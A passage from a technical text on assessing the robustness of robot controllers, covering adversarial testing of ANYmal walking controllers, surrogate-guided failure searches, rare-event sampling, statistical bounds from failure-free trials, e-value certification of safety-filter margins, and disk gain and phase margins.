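In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained adversaries against two neural walking controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was a small network with two hidden layers and no view of the terrain. The other, which uses a memory and a scan of the ground, was among the most robust walking controllers available. A team had relied on it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence research agency's competition for robots in tunnels and caves.

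The adversary's reward penalises it for every moment the robot stays up. Smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and overloading the motors guide the training before the adversary has caused any falls. Without further restrictions, the adversary learns to switch abruptly between the largest allowed values, as the worst push on the worked loop does. Real sensor errors rarely behave like this, so Shi and colleagues added a penalty on the adversary's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. The constant is hard to compute, so they penalised an upper bound on it, the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices.

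They first attacked the small controller as it walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The adversary could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. For comparison, they ran four standard push tests within the same force limits:

- a constant push, chosen at random
- a push chosen afresh at random every two seconds
- the maximum push, in a new random direction every two seconds
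- a single random push lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the four caused a single fall in 1,000 trials. The trained adversary made the robot fall every time.

Better searching explains only part of this difference. The adversary could change its push at every control step and react to the robot's joints, while the standard tests changed the push at most once every two seconds, so they never sampled most of the sequences available to the adversary. The 100 percent failure rate also doesn't apply to ordinary use, where wind and loose gravel aren't timed to the robot's stride. The result does show that the robot's margin against pushes is below 100 newtons, which the standard tests gave no sign of.

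People were not much better than the standard tests at making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and some of the walking commands. Three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary limited to a similar reaction speed and without access to the joint readings needed 1.38 seconds.

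The competition controller faced much tighter limits:

| What the adversary could change | Largest change allowed |
|---|---|
| Commanded forward and sideways speed | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Error in the robot's estimate of its own orientation | ±3° |
| Force on each foot | ±15 N |

No value could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one time step of 0.02 seconds, so a swing from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds. The 3° limit is realistic, because Shi and colleagues compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion-capture data and found errors of almost 3° during an ordinary indoor walk on flat ground.

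Within these limits, commands and orientation errors alone made the simulated robot fall on flat ground. Shi and colleagues then repeated the attack on the real robot without the foot forces, which they could not reproduce accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the real robot lost its balance too, and they stopped the trial early to protect it. With the errors scaled down to 2°, the robot stayed up in both simulation and reality.

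The real robot fell at 3°, so its margin is at most 3°. The pass at 2° is weaker evidence because that test used a scaled-down version of an attack designed for 3°. An adversary trained specifically for 2° might have found a different sequence that made the robot fall.

When Shi and colleagues allowed only one kind of disturbance (commands, orientation errors or foot forces), no adversary toppled the competition controller, but combining any two of the three did. Testing one kind of disturbance at a time would therefore have missed the weakness, as it did with the spinning satellite.

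Conventional controllers can have such weaknesses too. Shi and colleagues used the same method to topple a simulated quadruped under model predictive control, which plans each step by optimising over the equations of motion.

### Attack, retrain and attack again

An engineer can use the failures from a search as training data. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this on the small controller. They deliberately limited their first adversary to pushing the robot sideways in one direction. It made the robot fall, and they retrained the controller against it. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained controller and let it push in both directions. It made the robot fall again, mostly with pushes from the side that the first adversary had not been allowed to use.

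The same thing can happen when the adversary is unrestricted. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a controller with mostly forward or backward random pushes, which left it weak against pushes from either side. The first adversary could push from either side but settled on one. Retraining made the robot more robust on that side only, and a second adversary then exploited the other. After a second round of retraining, the controller resisted pushes from both sides better. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure.

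A robot's overall margin is only as large as its margin in the weakest direction. If a robot tolerates 60 newtons from either side and retraining raises the figure on the left to 90, its overall margin is still 60. If the original attack no longer succeeds after retraining, that shows only that the retraining fixed that particular weakness. Reporting the margin in the weakest direction is more informative. *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) does this for a simulated six-legged robot, which was least tolerant of sideways disturbances and could recover from sudden changes in sideways velocity of up to 0.803 metres per second.

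Retraining worked better for the competition controller. Shi and colleagues replaced 5 percent of the random disturbances in its training with attacks from an adversary that could use commands, orientation errors and foot forces. A new adversary then failed to topple the robot under the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also stayed upright when an operator disturbed it further during an attack. Retraining changed the controller's speed-tracking error by less than 0.01 metres per second on all four terrains tested, so it became more robust with little loss of accuracy.

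This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't prove a margin of 5°. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantee of finding every weakness. They also did not attack the 208 measurements of ground height that the controller receives, and doing so could reveal other weaknesses.

Training for robustness can also make a controller worse at its main task. The ship controllers that Müller and colleagues trained on scenarios found by search complied with the rules in about 90 percent of random encounters, up from 78.3 percent. But they reached their destination in only about 45 percent of random scenarios, compared with 75.1 percent for the original controller.

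Fixed tests remain common, partly because they make controllers easy to compare. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) tests walking controllers on the same 60 disturbances, and its learned controllers survive every one up to 2.0 metres per second in all directions. The paper warns that training can optimise a controller for this set. A high score on a published set of disturbances is therefore weak evidence that a controller will survive others.

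### Faster searches with learned surrogates

Running every candidate disturbance in a detailed simulator can be slow. A surrogate is a faster model that predicts which disturbances will probably cause failure, so the simulator only has to test the most likely ones.

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict which starting poses would make a humanoid controller fall. The finished controller fell too rarely to provide enough training data, so they used falls from earlier versions, which had fallen often. The network reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a failure from about 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid, and from 1,000 to 5 on a simulated driving task. The method assumes that the finished controller fails in ways related to its earlier versions, so it could miss a weakness that appeared late in training.

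*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and predicts the whole episode. Its surrogate is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will unfold one step at a time. The world model is trained on the observations and actions recorded during the controller's training, including what the controller tends to do. For each new test, it generates several imagined episodes and averages their predicted chances of failure. Scoring a test takes about a millisecond per model, and the real simulator then checks the 50 tests that the search selects.

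They tested the method on three tasks. In Parking, a car has to reach a free space without hitting other vehicles. In Humanoid, a simulated body has to stay upright for 300 steps. In DonkeyCar, a car has to follow a winding road using camera images. The table gives the average number of new failures among 50 simulator runs for the best search of each kind:

| Task | DreamTest | Competing surrogates | Random testing and fuzzing |
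|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.7 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

Fuzzing makes random changes to earlier tests and runs them in the simulator. The advantage over the best competing surrogate was 29, 22 and 79 percent, although it was not statistically significant on Humanoid. The gap between searches with any kind of surrogate and searches without one is much larger.

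Xu and colleagues also found that failure counts in this field can be badly inflated when they come from training logs, because the controller may have improved since a test was logged. When they reran logged tests with the finished controllers, 2.0 percent of the results changed in Parking, 7.9 percent in Humanoid and 10.0 percent in DonkeyCar. Even the small change in Parking greatly reduced the failure count, because failures were rare there. Of the roughly 118 logged Parking failures that they reran, 71 were now passes.

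Searches that start from known failures can also find the same ones again. In DonkeyCar, an evolutionary search guided by DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures per 50 runs, but 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log and only 3.8 were new. Ranking 3,000 fresh candidates and running the best 50 gave 12.2 new failures. A failure counted as new if its test differed from every logged failure after rounding to four decimal places, so near-copies could count. Xu and colleagues therefore also grouped the failures by how the car left the road. On average, the evolutionary search covered 1.1 groups and the ranking covered 4.8.

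The size of the smallest disturbance that causes failure matters more for estimating a margin than the number of failures found. A surrogate model can help find that disturbance. An inaccurate surrogate cannot produce false failures, because the simulator confirms each one, but the search can miss real failures if it skips tests that the surrogate wrongly scores as safe.

### Estimating how often failures occur

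A search for the mildest failure does not show how likely any failure is. Rare-event simulation tries to estimate this without millions of runs, usually by importance sampling. The engineer draws disturbances from a distribution $q$ that produces many failures, and then gives each failure a weight to correct for how much more often $q$ produces it than the real distribution $p$:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, F(x_i)$$

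where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if disturbance $x_i$ causes a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that the strength $X$ of a sideways gust follows a standard normal distribution, with positive values for gusts from the left, and that a robot falls if $X$ is at least 4. The probability of a fall is about 0.0000317, or one gust in 31,600, so 1,000 ordinary trials would probably include no falls. If the engineer instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4, about half of them cause falls. Each fall receives the weight $e^{8-4x}$, which is 0.000335 for a gust of exactly 4 and smaller for stronger ones. With 1,000 trials, the estimated probability of a fall has a relative standard error of about 7 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about seven million trials to be as precise.

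Suppose the robot has a second, unnoticed weakness and also falls if $X$ is −3.5 or less, which raises the true probability of a fall to 0.000264. A distribution centred on 4 produces a gust of −3.5 or below about three times in a hundred trillion draws, so the trials never include one. The engineer still estimates a probability of about 0.0000317, with an apparent error of 7 percent, but the true probability is more than eight times higher.

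*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this happens in general for examples of this kind. The method is still technically unbiased. In an extremely large number of trials, a few falls from the right would turn up with weights in the billions and correct the average. But in any realistic number of trials, the estimate is too low, and the usual error calculation does not reveal it.

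The remedy is to sample around every failure region, for example by drawing half the gusts from around 4 and half from around −3.5. That requires knowing where the regions are. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses distributions with heavier tails, which produce more extreme values and so are more likely to find an unknown region. Its test problems include one with three failure regions, where adaptive methods can easily overlook the third. Arief and colleagues instead learn an outer boundary around the failures and estimate the probability of crossing it. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability rather than an estimate that may be too low, but it relies on assumptions about the shape of the failure region.

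Missing a region does not always matter. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that the standard criteria can give too much weight to secondary regions. If the robot's second weakness began at −5 instead of −3.5, missing it would lower the estimate by less than 1 percent. But an engineer who has not found a region cannot tell whether missing it is harmless.

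As a safeguard, testers can also run some ordinary random trials, which take little compute. In 20,000 of them, the robot with the weakness at −3.5 would fall about five times. The importance-sampling estimate predicts fewer than one fall, so five would be a clear sign that the search had missed something.

### What a failed search shows

If a search finds no failure, there may be none within the limits, or the search may have missed it. The second happened in the quadruped study when Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary for lowering the walking controller's own reward. The adversary learned to make the robot walk badly rather than fall, because walking badly reduced the controller's reward more. Another adversary with a better reward function did cause falls. Anyone who had tried only the first adversary could have concluded that the controller was safe.

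A search that finds no failure therefore gives no lower bound on the margin. Random trials without a failure give a statistical bound on the failure rate, provided that they represent real conditions. A search does not give even this bound, because its trials are chosen deliberately.

A search that finds no failure can be better evidence of robustness than a pass in random trials. Suppose that half of all controllers of some type have a weakness within the limits, and that a search finds it 90 percent of the time when it exists. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the controller has such a weakness falls from 50 to about 9 percent. If random testing finds the weakness only 5 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance to just 49 percent. The four push tests on the small quadruped controller were closer to the random testing in this example, since they passed a controller that the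 adversary could topple every time.

The 90 percent figure is hard to justify. An engineer can estimate it by planting known weaknesses in similar controllers and counting how many the search finds, much as Shi and colleagues did when they left one controller untrained against sideways pushes. The estimate may no longer hold once the controller has trained against the same search, because training removes the weaknesses that the search is good at finding and can leave the others. A search with a different reward or different kinds of disturbance is then a better check than repeating the old one.

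## What a finite number of tests can guarantee statistically

A controller that passes every random trial may still fail in others, but the results can support a claim such as "fails less than once in a hundred trials at this delay". The number of trials needed for such a claim is easy to calculate.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a controller fails each trial with probability $p$ and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Once $n$ is large enough to bring this chance down to $\delta$, a controller with a failure rate of $p$ or worse would rarely produce a clean record. The engineer can then claim, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the failure rate is below $p$. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

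$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence, $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The ratio is 298.07, so the claim requires 299 trials without a failure. At this confidence and for small $p$, the ratio is close to $3/p$, so showing a failure rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many trials.

An engineer who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs 473 trials for the same claim. Deciding afterwards doesn't work. Someone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 299 clean trials in a row from almost any controller. A controller that fails 2 percent of the time would take about 21,000 trials on average.

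The formula also shows that a short series of tests establishes little. Turchetta and colleagues accepted a delay as stable after five clean runs out of five, which rules out only failure rates above 45 percent. Their best training method had no failures in 25 runs on the real pendulum. That would give a bound of 11 percent if the runs were independent, but they came from five controllers with five runs each. If each controller either always balances the pendulum or never does, the 25 runs reveal no more about the training method than one run per controller would, and the bound goes back to 45 percent.

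Even with independent trials, the bound holds only for conditions drawn in the same way as the tested ones. A thousand random pushes without a fall, as in the quadruped study by Shi and colleagues, put the fall rate below 0.3 percent for random pushes of that kind, but do not bound it for pushes chosen by an adversary.

### A delay margin with a failure rate attached

To apply the bound to a margin, the engineer needs a separate set of trials for each delay or gain, because trials without failures at 0.1 seconds of extra delay do not bound the failure probability at 0.2 seconds.

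Suppose an engineer wants a delay margin for the underwater vehicle with a learned controller, and runs 299 trials at each of eight delays from 0.05 to 0.40 seconds. Each trial starts from a random state with a random current and payload, and the vehicle has to reach a new heading and hold it. The engineer reports the longest delay at which the vehicle succeeded in all 299 trials.

If the true failure rate is exactly 1 percent at all eight delays, each delay has about a 5 percent chance of a clean record by luck. The chance that at least one does is 33 percent, so an engineer using this procedure would make a false claim a third of the time. The usual correction divides $\delta$ by the number of delays. With $\delta = 0.05/8$, the formula gives 505 trials per delay, or 4,040 in all.

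Testing the delays in increasing order avoids the correction. The engineer starts at 0.05 seconds, moves to the next longer delay only after 299 trials without a failure, and stops at the first failure. The engineer can then make a false claim only if the controller passes all 299 trials at the first delay whose true failure rate is 1 percent or more. The chance of that is at most 5 percent, however many delays come after it.

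If the vehicle passes every trial at the first five delays and then fails in trial 112 at 0.30 seconds, the engineer has used 1,607 trials. The engineer can then say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 percent at each tested delay up to 0.25 seconds. The failure also shows that the strict delay margin is 0.30 seconds or less. The vehicle could still fail in almost one trial in a hundred at 0.25 seconds, and nobody tested the delays between the chosen values. At two minutes per trial on hardware, each delay the vehicle passes takes ten hours to test.

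### One failure in a billion hours

For continuous operation, the same calculation shows that claiming less than one failure in a billion hours, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, of testing without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite this failure rate as the usual requirement for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft. The requirement is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years.

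Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough to make testing practical when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

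Repairing faults as they appear does not avoid this problem either. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard growth model, which predicts how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, to test data from six programs. For one program, the model predicted that 23 bugs would have to be removed and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity. Retraining a neural network may do the same, because it can change the network's response to every input, so failure-free trials from before the retraining no longer count as evidence.

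Bayesian statistics leads to a similar conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure should give even odds to another $t_0$ hours without one. To give even odds to a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing, an observer must have given it roughly even odds before the test began.

People have replied to this argument in several ways:

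- **Faster tests.** Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a slow system that a computer can test much faster than real time. A program that handles one input a day, at a tenth of a second per test, would need 1.3 years. Flight controllers handle ten or more inputs a second, so they gain nothing from this. Parallel simulation changes the numbers, since 10,000 simulated vehicles running at 100 times real speed would log 3 billion hours in about four months. But those hours count only towards the reliability of the simulated loop.
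- **Other evidence.** A good record with similar products should raise confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next success with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, that leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short.
- **Lower requirements.** Engineers can add independent protection so that no single program needs such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. That level takes about 30,000 clean demands, which is feasible.

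Controllers can also be tested under harsher conditions than they will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini describe this as ordinary engineering practice, but say it requires a stress that engineers can identify and a system that responds to it continuously, and software usually has neither. Control loops come closer to meeting both requirements, because added delay and gain are obvious stresses and vehicles obey continuous physics. A vehicle that never fails in tests with 0.25 seconds of extra delay probably fails very rarely without it. Estimating that failure rate is hard, because it requires a model of how the rate falls as the delay shrinks. Higher gain is also not always the harsher condition, since some loops become unstable when the gain drops.

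The difficulty has persisted since 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but warns that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### The scenario approach and conformal prediction

The scenario approach extends the zero-failure bound to numbers the engineer chooses after seeing the data. Suppose a factory makes vehicles that differ slightly in weight, battery and rudder. The engineer picks 299 at random, raises the gain on each until it fails, and reports the lowest gain that caused a failure. With 95 percent confidence, at most 1 percent of the factory's vehicles fail below the reported gain.

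The required sample is still 299 vehicles because the engineer has chosen only one number. Each additional adjustable number makes it easier to fit the sample by luck, so the same claim takes 473 vehicles with two numbers and about 1,570 with ten. These figures require the vehicles to be independent draws from one distribution and the design problem to be convex, meaning that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Training a neural network is not convex and involves thousands of numbers or more, so the approach is of little use there. It works better after training, for setting a gain limit or a safety distance using fresh data.

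Conformal prediction relies on ranking. Suppose an engineer has measured a model's largest prediction error on each of 99 runs and is about to make one more. If the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new run has a 1 percent chance of having the largest error. The new run's error therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding the largest of the 99 measured errors, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

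This takes 99 runs instead of 299 because the guarantee is weaker. The 1 percent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have collected. For the set actually collected, the true rate of exceeding the limit has a 37 percent chance of being above 1 percent.

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but successive moments of a single run usually are not. When a wave causes one error, another is likely to follow a moment later. The usual solution is to treat each whole run as one observation, as in this example.

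A controller that reacts to its own data causes a harder problem. Suppose a robot's prediction error at 1 metre per second is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 5 centimetres. The largest error in 99 runs will be about 4.95 centimetres. The engineer replaces a more cautious safety distance with this one, and the controller responds by taking corners at 1.5 metres per second. If errors grow in proportion to speed, they now range up to 7.5 centimetres, and about a third exceed the safety distance instead of 1 percent. The old and new runs are not exchangeable, because the safety distance computed from the old runs changed the controller's behaviour in the new ones.

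Statisticians have developed versions that allow for such shifts. In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) object that these versions need extra regularity assumptions and calibration data collected in advance, and they propose a different kind of test.

### Evidence that an engineer can check at any time

The method uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from data, whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A very large e-value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

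Betting is a good way to picture it. Take the hypothesis that a robot comes closer to an obstacle than predicted with a probability of at least $\alpha$ at every step. A sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and bets against this. Let $Z_t$ be 1 if the event happens at step $t$ and 0 if not. The money then changes according to

$$E_{t+1} = E_t\left[1 + \lambda(\alpha - Z_t)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, each clean step multiplies the money by 1.05 and each event multiplies it by 0.55. If the risk really is 10 percent, the average factor is $0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1$, so the bet is fair. If the risk is higher, the sceptic loses on average.

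Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a bettor ever turns 1 unit into $1/\delta$ units to $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the target is 20. Since $1.05^{61}$ is 19.6 and $1.05^{62}$ is 20.6, the sceptic reaches it after 62 clean steps. The engineer can check the total after every step and stop as soon as it reaches 20, which is why statisticians call the test anytime-valid.

The zero-failure bound needs only 29 clean trials for the same 10 percent limit and 95 percent confidence, so this flexibility requires about twice as many steps. However, an event does not end the test; the sceptic just needs about 12 more clean steps to make up for it. At the largest permitted bet, $\lambda = 1/(1-\alpha)$, a clean step multiplies the sceptic's money by 1.11 and an event reduces it to zero. The sceptic then needs 29 clean steps in a row, as in the zero-failure test.

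No single bet size suits every case. If the true risk is 8 percent, the bettor with $\lambda = 0.5$ tends to lose money in the long run, even though the hypothesis is false. Trakas and colleagues therefore split the starting money among several bet sizes and add up the results.

The test doesn't require independent data. Each bet only has to be fair or unfavorable given everything that has happened so far. The controller can react to past data in any way without invalidating the test, because it chooses its command before the next observation arrives. Trakas and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Snyder and colleagues that also uses sequential tests, to compare robot policies, but those tests rely on independent evaluation trials. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) is a parallel effort to monitor learned safety certificates during operation.

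### From evidence to a smaller safety margin

Trakas and colleagues use the test to set the margin in a safety filter. The filter relies on a control barrier function, a number $h$ computed from the robot's state that is zero or more whenever the robot is safe. In their maze, $h$ is roughly the clearance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance needed for braking. In one step, $h$ may fall by at most a quarter of its current value, so it can approach zero but not cross it. The filter takes the command from any controller, including a neural network, and changes it as little as possible to satisfy this limit.

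The filter predicts the next state from a nominal model, so it keeps a margin $c$ for model error. If $h$ is now 20 centimetres, it must be at least 15 at the next step. With a margin of 0.5 centimetres, the filter accepts only commands with a predicted $h$ of at least 15.5. This margin works in the opposite direction from a gain margin found by testing, because it is the error the filter allows for, and a smaller value lets the robot move more freely.

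After each step, the method calculates the barrier loss, which is how far the observed $h$ fell short of the prediction, or zero if it did not. In the example, an observed $h$ of 15.2 gives a loss of 0.3 centimetres, within the margin. An observed $h$ of 14.7 gives a loss of 0.8 centimetres and breaks the rule, although the robot is still 14.7 centimetres from the edge of the safe set.

The robot starts with a large fallback margin known to be safe. Meanwhile, the method tests seven smaller candidates, from 30 to 90 percent of the fallback. It keeps a running total of evidence for each candidate, and a step counts against a candidate if the loss exceeded that candidate's value. The method certifies a candidate when its total reaches $1/\delta$. Larger candidates always have at least as much evidence as smaller ones, so $\delta$ covers all seven together, for much the same reason that testing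 delays in order needs no correction.

A certificate of this kind concerns the past, because rejecting the hypothesis that the risk was at least $\alpha$ at every step shows only that it was below $\alpha$ at some step. Trakas and colleagues illustrate this with synthetic stock prices and a margin set at a daily loss of 2.3 percent. The test certified this margin on day 725, but its risk later rose above the 5 percent limit again.

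The risk could have risen since a certificate's test, so the method calculates a limit on this rise from how far the robot's state has moved, how much its command has changed, and how much the disturbances may have shifted. The controller uses the candidate only if $\alpha$ plus this limit stays within a second, higher limit $\alpha_0$. Otherwise it returns to the fallback. New tests start at regular intervals to keep the certificates recent, and the tests share the total error budget $\delta$.

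### The maze results

Trakas and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot in a 9-by-9-metre maze with walls and 13 cones. At each 0.2-second step, a disturbance moved the robot by up to 1 centimetre in a random direction. The disturbance's typical size drifted slowly. The underlying controller was a conventional steering rule with fixed gains, so the experiment did not involve a neural network.

They compared the method with two fixed margins, zero and the 1-centimetre fallback, and with two online baselines. Adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking both raise the margin after a loss that exceeds it and lower it otherwise, to keep the long-run share of such losses near 30 percent. The table gives averages over 200 runs per method, with $\alpha_0 = 0.30$, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.20$ for the certified versions:

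| Method | Average margin (fallback = 1) | Mission time | Steps that broke the barrier rule | Runs where the risk ever exceeded 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of zero | 0 | 48.7 s | 24.9% | – |
| Fixed fallback margin | 1.00 | 54.4 s | 0.0% | 0% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.22 | – | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| Quantile tracking | 0.50 | 51.2 s | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Certified, loosest limit on risk increase | 0.97 | 54.4 s | 0.1% | 0% |
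| Certified, tightest limit on risk increase | 0.52 | 51.3 s | 7.4% | 0% |

Breaking the barrier rule means that $h$ fell by more than a quarter in one step, not that a collision occurred. The last column concerns the calculated probability that the next loss would exceed the margin in use, whether or not it did. By the zero-failure bound, a count of zero in 200 runs implies a rate below 1.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, well within the 20 percent that the theorem allows.

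The tightest version almost halves the margin and saves about 3 seconds out of 54. The loosest saves nothing, so most of the benefit comes from the detailed geometric analysis behind the tighter limit. Quantile tracking achieves nearly the same margin and time without that analysis, but its risk peaked at 34 percent in an average run, compared with 20 percent for the tightest certified version. The last column is slightly unfair to the two baselines, which target an average over time rather than a limit at every step.

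The mission times also show that the maze was easy to complete. A run that did not reach the goal counted as 120 seconds, so the short times with little spread imply that every run with a margin of zero reached the goal. So did every run with no filter, in about 42 seconds. In a second experiment, in a corridor with cones, robots without a filter collided every time, but a filter with a margin of zero again got them all through. The experiments support the claims about risk, but they can't show that certified margins prevent collisions that smaller margins would allow.

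### What the guarantee needs, and what it is worth over a whole run

A limit of 30 percent per step is very loose for a mission of about 250 steps. Trakas and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set at any time up to step $T$:

$$\delta + 1 - (1-\alpha_0)^{T-n_0}$$

Here $n_0$ is the initial period in which no certificate can exist yet and the robot must use the fallback. With the settings in the table, it lasts 7 steps. With $\alpha_0 = 0.30$ and $\delta = 0.20$, the formula gives 0.50 one step later, then 0.71, 0.86 and 0.96. At the fifth step it exceeds 1, at 1.03, so the bound guarantees nothing from then on. This happens 2.4 seconds into a mission of more than 50 seconds. Trakas and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from their formula.

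The robot is far safer than the bound suggests, because the bound counts every loss above the margin as an exit from the safe set. The filter ensures that the next $h$ is at least $0.75h + c$ minus the loss. With losses of at most 1 centimetre and a margin of at least 0.3 centimetres, $h$ can become negative only if it is already below 0.93 centimetres. Otherwise, a loss above the margin only brings the robot a little closer to the obstacle than planned. This argument relies on the known 1-centimetre limit on the disturbance, not on the statistical test.

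A useful bound for the whole mission would need a much lower risk per step. To keep the part that grows with time below 5 percent over 250 steps, $\alpha_0$ would have to be about 0.0002. Certifying that at 95 percent confidence would take about 15,000 clean steps, or 50 minutes of driving for a mission of less than one minute, which is a small-scale version of the billion-hour problem.

The guarantee also depends on prior knowledge, including a fallback margin that is feasible in every state and larger than any loss that can occur while the robot uses it. In the simulation this is true by construction, but on a real floor a wheel could slip by 3 centimetres, and the test would not have ruled that out beforehand. Someone must therefore already know a safe margin before the method can reduce it.

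The other is the limit on how fast the risk can rise. For the maze, Trakas and colleagues calculated it from the obstacle geometry, the random direction of the disturbance and a known maximum rate of drift. They also varied the drift for one of the intermediate versions with $\alpha = 0.20$. The average margin was 62 percent of the fallback at the standard rate of 0.0005 per step, but went back to 100 percent at ten times that rate. At the higher rate, the gap between $\alpha$ and $\alpha_0$ is used up 20 steps after a test begins, and even a clean first test takes 18 steps.

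Without the allowance for rising risk, the risk exceeded 30 percent in 5.5 percent of maze runs at the standard drift and 12 percent at the faster one. In the corridor, it did so in 16 and 20 percent of runs, respectively. Halving the allowance caused no such runs in any of the four cases, so the full allowance seems quite cautious. An engineer with a real robot would not know how much of that caution is unnecessary, because the simulations contained no model error except the disturbance they were built to handle.

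## Certified gain and phase margins for neural-network controllers

A certificate requires no trials, but the engineer must first describe its uncertainty set mathematically. For gain and phase, this set is usually a disk of complex numbers.

### The disk margin

Suppose something in the real plant multiplies the loop transfer function $L$ by a complex number $f$. The magnitude of $f$ is the change in gain and its angle is the change in phase, so $f = 1$ means no change. The symmetric disk of size $\alpha$ contains every

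$$f = \frac{1 + \delta/2}{1 - \delta/2}, \qquad |\delta| < \alpha$$

where $\delta$ is also complex. A real $\delta$ changes only the gain, by a factor between $(2-\alpha)/(2+\alpha)$ and $(2+\alpha)/(2-\alpha)$. An imaginary $\delta$ changes only the phase, by up to $2\arctan(\alpha/2)$. Any other $\delta$ changes both. The disk margin is the largest $\alpha$ for which the loop stays stable for every $f$ in the disk.

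The loop reaches the border of instability when $fL = -1$ at some frequency, which means $f = -1/L$. Solving the definition of $f$ for $\delta$ gives $\delta = 2(f-1)/(f+1)$, and inserting $f = -1/L$ gives $\delta = 2(1+L)/(1-L)$. The smallest such $\delta$ over all frequencies sets the margin:

$$\alpha = \min_\omega \frac{2\,|1 + L(j\omega)|}{|1 - L(j\omega)|}$$

For the example loop $L(s) = 1/(s(s+1)^2)$, the minimum is about 0.33, at 0.75 radians per second. This guarantees stability for gains between 0.72 and 1.39 times the normal value, or 2.9 decibels either way, and for phase changes of up to 18.5°. Changing gain and phase one at a time gave margins of 6.0 decibels and 21.4°.

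The lower figures reflect a real limit, because the loop fails at the edge of this disk and no larger symmetric disk would be safe. At the critical frequency, the loop fails when $f = -1/L = 1.13 - 0.33j$, which is a gain increase of 18 percent combined with 16° of extra lag. An extra delay of 0.37 seconds would produce that lag.

Seiler and colleagues also define skewed disks, for plants whose gain is more likely to rise than to fall, or the reverse. One of these, centred on −1 in the plot of $L$, guarantees that the loop in the worked example stays stable if its gain rises to as much as 1.42 times its nominal value, but only down to 0.77 times if it falls.

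The number $f$ can also vary with frequency. The disk margin then covers any stable, linear unmodelled dynamics whose response stays inside the disk, such as a slightly slow actuator. With several channels, as in the spinning satellite, each channel has its own $f$.

### A proof for one neuron, by hand

A loop containing a neural network has no $L$ to put into the formula. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) instead describes both the disk and the network with inequalities between signals. For a loop with a single neuron, the proof is short enough to give in full.

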